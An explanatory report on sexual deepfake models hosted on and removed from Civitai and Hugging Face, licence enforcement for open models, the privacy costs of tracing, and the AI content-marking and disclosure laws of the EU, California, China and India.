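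Users responded by downloading the models and moving them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face after an organised effort to save them. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, but the share of models that reappeared is unknown, because the two counts come from different dates and nobody knows how many other models people saved privately or uploaded to other sites.

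Hugging Face already had rules against sexual content made without consent, but it enforced them slowly. According to Kamachee and colleagues, some models stayed online for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them. The news site Transformer sent the company links to models that could make sexual images of celebrities, including some teenagers. Hugging Face removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In a follow-up, Transformer found that most of the uploaders still appeared to have their accounts.

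By 2026, an archive had made many removals ineffective for anyone who knew where to look. Cui and colleagues followed links from the 4chan board and found 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual. Nearly all were on one site that collects models deleted elsewhere. Of the models there, 63% had disappeared from Hugging Face or Civitai at least once but could still be downloaded. Because the site specifically collects deleted models, this percentage doesn't measure how many deleted models reappear in general. Cui and colleagues withheld the site's name to avoid sending it visitors.

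### Removing a page and removing copies

Deleting a model's page stops new downloads from that address, but it doesn't remove the copies on people's computers, and anyone with a copy can share it again. A platform has much more control over tools that run on its own servers. Hugging Face hosts such tools on a service called Spaces. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the non-profit AI Forensics found image-editing tools there that could make sexual deepfakes. If Hugging Face shuts one down, visitors can no longer use it there, although someone with a copy could run it elsewhere.

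A platform could block repeat uploads by storing a hash of each file it removes, but this would catch only exact copies. If it also kept the removed models, it could in principle catch altered copies by comparing the weights.

Removing a model also erases evidence about it. The later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* warns that its download history excludes models that were no longer public when the researchers collected their data. The history is therefore least useful for models that platforms have removed as harmful. A platform could preserve this evidence by keeping the download count and the names of parent models after it deletes the files.

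Even so, removal can reduce harm by making a model harder to find. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles matter even when determined users can get around them, and 404 Media described Civitai's ban as a major blow to people who make these images. But neither measured how many images people made before and after the ban. The archive also makes it hard to know how long any effect would last.

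Developers may be able to do more before they release a model. Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai:

| Model | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 69 |

Stability AI trained the first generation on web data that included pornography. It filtered out adult content for the second, and seems to have stopped doing so for the third. The second generation has far fewer sexual variants, partly because people made few variants of it for any purpose. The share of variants that were sexual also fell, but much less than the number. Filtering may have contributed to the model's unpopularity, since some users complained that it was useless for sexual content, and changes in the model's design may have contributed too.

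To be able to withdraw a model, a developer has to keep back something users need. In one option Casper and colleagues describe, the developer publishes most of a network's layers and runs the rest on its own server. Users then depend on the server for every answer, so the developer can cut them off. But the constant exchange of data slows the model down, and attackers can reconstruct small missing parts. Another option is to tie the model to specific secure hardware, which many users don't have. Casper and colleagues see these arrangements as possible steps before a full release, because a model that depends on the developer's permission isn't really open.

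### What a licensor has to prove

A licence gives the developer a possible claim against people who misuse its model, but only if it can identify them. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model, and give Stable Diffusion as an example. That is largely true of someone who makes images at home, because the developer would probably never find out about the misuse. A company that sells a product built on the model is easier to find and has more to lose.

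A licensor needs a legal right to enforce its terms in court. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, because an algorithm sets them and copyright generally requires a human author. A contract can provide that right instead, but it usually binds only people who accepted it, and someone who got the model from an archive may not have done so. Licensors can create a record of acceptance by "gating" a model, which means requiring users to agree to conditions before they download it. In 2025 gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined in detail.

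The licensor also has to show that the accused model descends from its own. Casper and colleagues suggest that tests of model descent could help enforce licences, but these tests can't show that anyone broke a term. If a licence bans military use, the licensor needs evidence of that use, such as a contract, an internal document or a witness.

Depending on the country and the licence, a court might order the company to stop using the model or pay damages. The licensor can also end the licence, ask a platform to remove a derivative, or settle the dispute in return for proper credit. These remedies don't directly help a woman who finds sexual images of herself online, because she isn't a party to the licence. She normally has to rely on other laws.

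Evidence that a product uses an open model has often come from people who noticed something odd in the product. In March 2026, users of Cursor, a coding tool, spotted references linking its new Composer 2 model to Kimi, Moonshot AI's family of open models. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model had gone into the base.

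Cursor's confirmation establishes that its model was built on Kimi K2.5, but not that the company broke the licence. Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence that requires credit from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied. To prove a breach, Moonshot would have to show that Cursor had passed one of these thresholds, had not given the required credit and had no separate agreement allowing it to omit the credit. The proportion of computing that came from Kimi would matter only if the licence made an exception for heavily modified models.

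Admissions also resolved the questions about Mistral's leaked model and Llama3-V, but Huawei denied that Pangu descends from Qwen, and that dispute remains open. These cases suggest a similarity in weights or behaviour is most useful for getting a company to explain itself. If the company denies the link, the licensor needs stronger technical evidence or access to internal records.

### What tracing costs in privacy

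Platforms could learn much more about misuse if they recorded everyone who downloaded a model or generated an image, but the same records would expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous. If a journalist uses a hosted model to translate a leaked document, for example, the provider's logs may connect the document to her account, and a government could order the company to hand over those logs. Anthropic says it used request metadata to identify individual researchers at DeepSeek, which suggests that a provider may be able to infer a lot from ordinary records.

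A watermark that identified an account would increase the risk, because it would stay in the content when it was shared. If a dissident used a service with this kind of watermark to make a political cartoon, then posted the cartoon anonymously, anyone with the detector and the table of account numbers could identify the account without access to the dissident's computer or help from the site where the cartoon appeared. A later government could do this years after the cartoon was posted, and so could a thief who stole the table.

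Running an open model at home avoids both problems, so the lack of records that hides abuse also protects confidential work. Requiring people to give their names for every download would weaken this protection for everyone and do little to stop an abuser who got the model from a friend or an archive.

One reply to the privacy objection is that a mark or signed record can identify a system instead of a person, as Anthropic's text watermark does and Content Credentials normally do. A newsroom can use such a mark to learn that a model made a picture without learning who asked for it.

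This removes the most direct risk, but others remain. An investigator can learn from a mark that identifies the provider whose logs to demand. If the provider still has the text or picture on file, it could search for a match and find the account. The journalist's safety then depends on how long the provider keeps its logs and who can force it to search them. Deleting the logs sooner would protect her better, but would make it harder to find someone who had used the same service to make sexual images of a classmate.

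Account-level marks would be most useful when the provider had deleted its logs but the image was still online. They wouldn't help with a picture from an open model if the user had skipped the marking step. They would therefore expose some ordinary users of hosted services but miss many of the people who make sexual images with Stable Diffusion or Wan.

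## What do the laws on marking and disclosure require, and can they be enforced?

Companies used to decide whether to mark what their models produced. Laws in the EU, California, China and India now require many of them to mark it. Some of these laws also impose duties on the people who publish the content, the platforms that carry it and the makers of cameras and phones.

### The EU's duties to mark and to label

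Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, a provider whose system generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and the provider may take cost into account.

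Deployers have to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark for this. The European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must be able to notice the disclosure without a special tool.

Under the Act, a deepfake resembles a person, object, place or event that exists or plausibly could exist, and would falsely appear authentic. The law firm DLA Piper summarises examples from the Commission's guidelines in *Show your work* (2026). A video in which an avatar of a chief executive congratulates the staff is a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower isn't, because it defies physics.

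Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, such as removing dust spots or red eye from a photograph. They must mark the result when an AI tool replaces a face, changes someone's skin colour or summarises a text. Removing the two parked vehicles from the photograph of a fire hazard with an AI tool would presumably require a mark too, because the edit changed what the picture showed. The duty doesn't cover source code or output that only machines read.

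Deployers have exceptions too. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or satirical work, they may disclose it less obtrusively, for example in the end credits. Published text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and someone holds editorial responsibility. DLA Piper notes that this exception no longer applies if AI rewrites the text after the editor has approved it.

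Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems that were on the market before then have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their systems' output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, although incidental or unforeseeable use isn't enough by itself.

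The guidelines have less authority than the Act. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission postponed their formal adoption until translations were ready. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what Article 50 means.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't say which marking techniques to use. Those details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The Code concludes that no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements for most content, so providers who sign it generally have to use two layers of marking.

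The first layer is digitally signed metadata stating that AI generated or altered the content, and the second is an invisible watermark. The Code names no standard for the metadata, but IPTC says only the C2PA standard meets the description. Providers may add content fingerprints or logs of their output, but these can't replace the two main layers.

A Word document, PDF or web page can hold metadata, so text in these formats needs both metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer copied into an email, can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which the Code requires if the text is longer than 200 tokens. The Code accepts that the watermark may be less reliable in shorter text than in very long text, as OpenAI also found when it tested its own watermark.

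Signatories must provide a free detector for each mark they use. If the public may see the content, the public must also have access to the detector. For free-form text, however, providers may for now restrict access to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and the authorities. Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions on their text detectors appear to fit this exception.

The detection service must delete each submitted file immediately after checking it. On request, it must also provide a signed result containing a hash of the file and the time of the check, so that a newsroom, for example, could later show which file it had tested. A provider that stops offering its own detector without a replacement must give the detector to the authorities so that they can still check older content.

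At present, someone with an unattributed picture may have to try several companies' detectors. By 2 February 2027, signatories have to make this easier by adopting at least one of four solutions:

- a standard way to send a query to the right detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use
- a joint detector run by several providers
- another method that works comparably well

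A signpost that anyone can read may be easy to remove, but the watermark itself could remain.

Forensic detection of files that have lost their marks is optional, and providers that offer it may limit the results to experts. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. The first draft, from December 2025, had made it mandatory, according to the National Law Review.

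### Open-weight models and the companies that signed

An open-source licence doesn't exempt a complete AI system from Article 50. But DLA Piper reports that the guidelines don't directly cover the provider of a component, such as a model that isn't a system in itself. A developer that publishes a ready-to-use image generator would therefore have to mark its output, while one that publishes only the weights, for others to build into their own software, may have no such duty.

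The Code became less demanding of model developers over successive drafts. The first draft suggested encoding marks in the weights of open-weight models during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* reported in March 2026 that the second draft eased model providers' obligations. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, then asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models.

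The final version only encourages model developers to build in a watermark. Most signatories must also forbid users to remove metadata marks, but those providing open-source systems and models need only advise against it in the documentation. A stricter rule might have been impossible to meet, since ordinary fine-tuning or merging can erase a mark in the weights. But the current rules leave developers of open-weight models largely free to choose whether to mark.

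About 190 organisations had signed the EU AI Act's code of practice on transparency by the end of July, and the European Commission's list has since grown to 266. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models. Meta also signed. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) reports that the company has launched a research demonstration of a detector for its own images.

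Stability AI, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list of providers that have signed. Stability AI develops Stable Diffusion and Alibaba develops Wan, the two model families that stood out in the study of sexual deepfakes on 4chan. Not signing is legal, but companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission says that national authorities will assess them individually.

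### What the authorities can check

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both a system and the general-purpose model behind it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It is also responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

An authority can easily check whether a commercial image generator marks its output by generating some pictures, verifying their signatures and running the detector. It can then repeat the check after compressing, cropping, photographing, or printing and scanning the pictures. Under the Code, marks should withstand these and other alterations where feasible.

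Deciding whether the marks are good enough is harder, because the Code requires low error rates without giving a number. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that providers will at first rely on their own tests, because there are no widely accepted benchmarks. Google's comparison found that watermarks differ widely in how well they survive alterations. To fine a company for using a weak watermark, an authority would have to show that a better one was technically feasible for that company at a reasonable cost.

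Enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The EU has had little time to enforce the marking duty. So far the duty applies only to systems put on the market since 2 August 2026, and image generators that were already available have until 2 December to comply.

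### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act applies to developers of publicly available generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must mark images, video and audio with a hidden disclosure of the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer users a visible label and provide a free detector. The law doesn't cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

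Legislators amended the Act in October 2025, moving its start to 2 August 2026 and adding duties for other companies. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users any standard provenance data they find in a file and must not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and other recording devices must let users add such data to what they record.

The amendment also covers websites that offer generative AI systems for download. From 2027, they may not knowingly provide a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This comes closer to regulating the distribution of open-weight models than anything in Article 50. However, the operator of a site with two million models may not know which of them add disclosures, and the rule can't affect copies that people already have.

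China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer AI generation services must add hidden metadata to the content and, in many cases, a label that people can see or hear. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and, if they find it, label the posts as AI-generated. If a file has no metadata but the user declares it as AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds other signs of generation, it labels the file as suspected AI-generated content. The measures don't set their own fines, so penalties come from existing laws.

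To apply the "suspected" label, platforms must rely on the kind of evidence that the EU's Code treats as immature. If they used detectors like the specialised ones Yu and colleagues tested, most "suspected" labels would be wrong wherever generated pictures were rare.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic pictures, audio or video must label the results and embed permanent metadata where feasible. Large social platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic uploads. A platform that knowingly ignores these duties can lose its legal protection against claims over what users post.

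| | Developers and AI services | Platforms | Device makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mark output and make it detectable | No marking duty under Article 50 | No duty |
| California | Add hidden disclosures and offer a detector | Keep and show provenance data from 2027 | Offer provenance data from 2028 |
| China | Add labels and metadata | Check uploads and label them | No duty |
| India | Add labels and metadata | Ask users, check their answers and label uploads | No duty |

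### Disclosing training data

The novelist couldn't use any of these marks to find out whether a company had trained its chatbot on her books. A separate part of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must use the European Commission's template, and the duty applies even if they release the model openly.

In the template, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe their licensed, user-supplied and synthetic data. For material scraped from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can give a shorter list. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

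California's training data law, AB 2013, has required a similar summary since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets and state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether they used synthetic data.

Neither law requires a list of individual works. If a company named Books3 in its summary, the novelist could look for her books in copies or indexes of that dataset. But if the company named only the domain of a website that hosts thousands of books, she wouldn't know whether it had collected hers.

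A regulator could easily check whether a summary has all the required parts and whether it contradicts the developer's papers or model cards. An omission is harder to prove. If a model reproduced long passages from a source missing from the summary, that would be good grounds for an inquiry, but the passages could have come from another website, so the regulator would need the developer's records. The AI Office can request documents from developers of general-purpose models, but the Act's introductory text says that it shouldn't check the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

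### An unmarked picture from a private computer

Suppose someone in the EU downloads an open image model and merges it with a variant that another user published. They run the merged model at home with software that adds no watermark or metadata. They generate a realistic picture of the local mayor taking a bribe and post it under a false name.

If the person acted privately, they probably had no duty to label the picture. The Commission says in its answers that the AI Act does not cover someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. A May 2026 draft of the guidelines was stricter. According to Conventus Law, it did not apply the exception for personal use in a similar example, where someone shared a deepfake of a mayor to criticise policy decisions. A court might still have to settle the question.

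A political consultant who made the same picture for a client would be a deployer and would have to label it. So would someone who regularly earned money from such pictures.

| Who was involved | Duty under Article 50 | Can an authority find them? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private person who made the picture | Probably none | Perhaps, through the platform's account records | Files on their computer |
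| Consultant who made it for a client | Label the deepfake | Often, through the client | Contracts, messages and files |
| Developer of the original model | Mark output if it released a complete system | Yes | The official release, which the authority can test |
| Person who published the variant | Unclear, because a variant may be only a component | Sometimes only a username | The model's page and weights |
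| Social platform | None | Yes | Upload records |

The picture is weak evidence against any of them. Forensic detection might suggest which family of models made it, such as Stable Diffusion XL, but it couldn't reliably identify a private merged model that nobody else had seen. The police would first have to find the person, probably through the platform's records, and search their computer. They could then compare the merged model's weights with those of its suspected parents.

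Even if the authority traced the picture to a particular model, the developer might have broken no rule. A developer that had released a complete system that marked its output could reply that the user had removed the marking step. The authority could run the official release to check whether it marks its output. Article 50 requires marks to be robust only as far as technically feasible, and no known method reliably prevents the user of an open model from removing them.

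The social platform has no duty under Article 50 either. Mishcon de Reya reports that the guidelines "strongly encourage" intermediaries to preserve marks, but here there is no mark to preserve. The law firm Slaughter and May asks whether a platform should be liable for carrying a deepfake, or the provider if its marking fails. In this example, neither might be liable for the missing mark, though the mayor might still have a claim under other laws, such as defamation.

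The rules elsewhere would help only a little more. California's platform duty applies to provenance data present in the file. In India, the platform would have to ask the person whether the picture was synthetic, but they could lie. In China, the platform might label the picture as suspected synthetic content if its detector found traces of generation. None of these measures would identify who made the picture.

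### The case for the laws despite this gap

The person in the example is willing to find, modify and run an open model. Many people instead use a commercial service and leave its settings alone. If the law requires the service to mark the pictures it generates, theirs can be marked without any effort from them.

Suppose 20% of the pictures on a platform are AI-generated, and a law raises the share of these that are marked when they are made from 40% to 80%. If detectors can still find the mark in 90% of marked pictures, they would identify 72% of the generated pictures instead of 36%. Ignoring false positives, the probability that a picture without a detectable mark is AI-generated would fall from about 14% to 6.5%.

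Someone who wants to deceive the public has a reason to choose a tool that doesn't mark its output, so the average of 6.5% may be far too low for a damaging picture of a mayor just before an election. If people learn to expect marks on generated pictures, they may trust an unmarked fake more than they do now.

The laws can also make existing technology more useful. Before they took effect, a company could watermark its pictures and keep the detector private. A signatory to the EU's Code must give the public a detector for pictures, document its tests and make its system work with other companies' systems. These requirements help newsrooms, even though the detectors will miss the output of modified open models.

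The duty to label deepfakes doesn't depend on a technical mark. If an advertising agency publishes an unlabelled deepfake that it made with an open model, an authority knows whom to question. The authority may be able to prove the case from the agency's invoices, messages and working files, even if no detector can identify the picture as generated.
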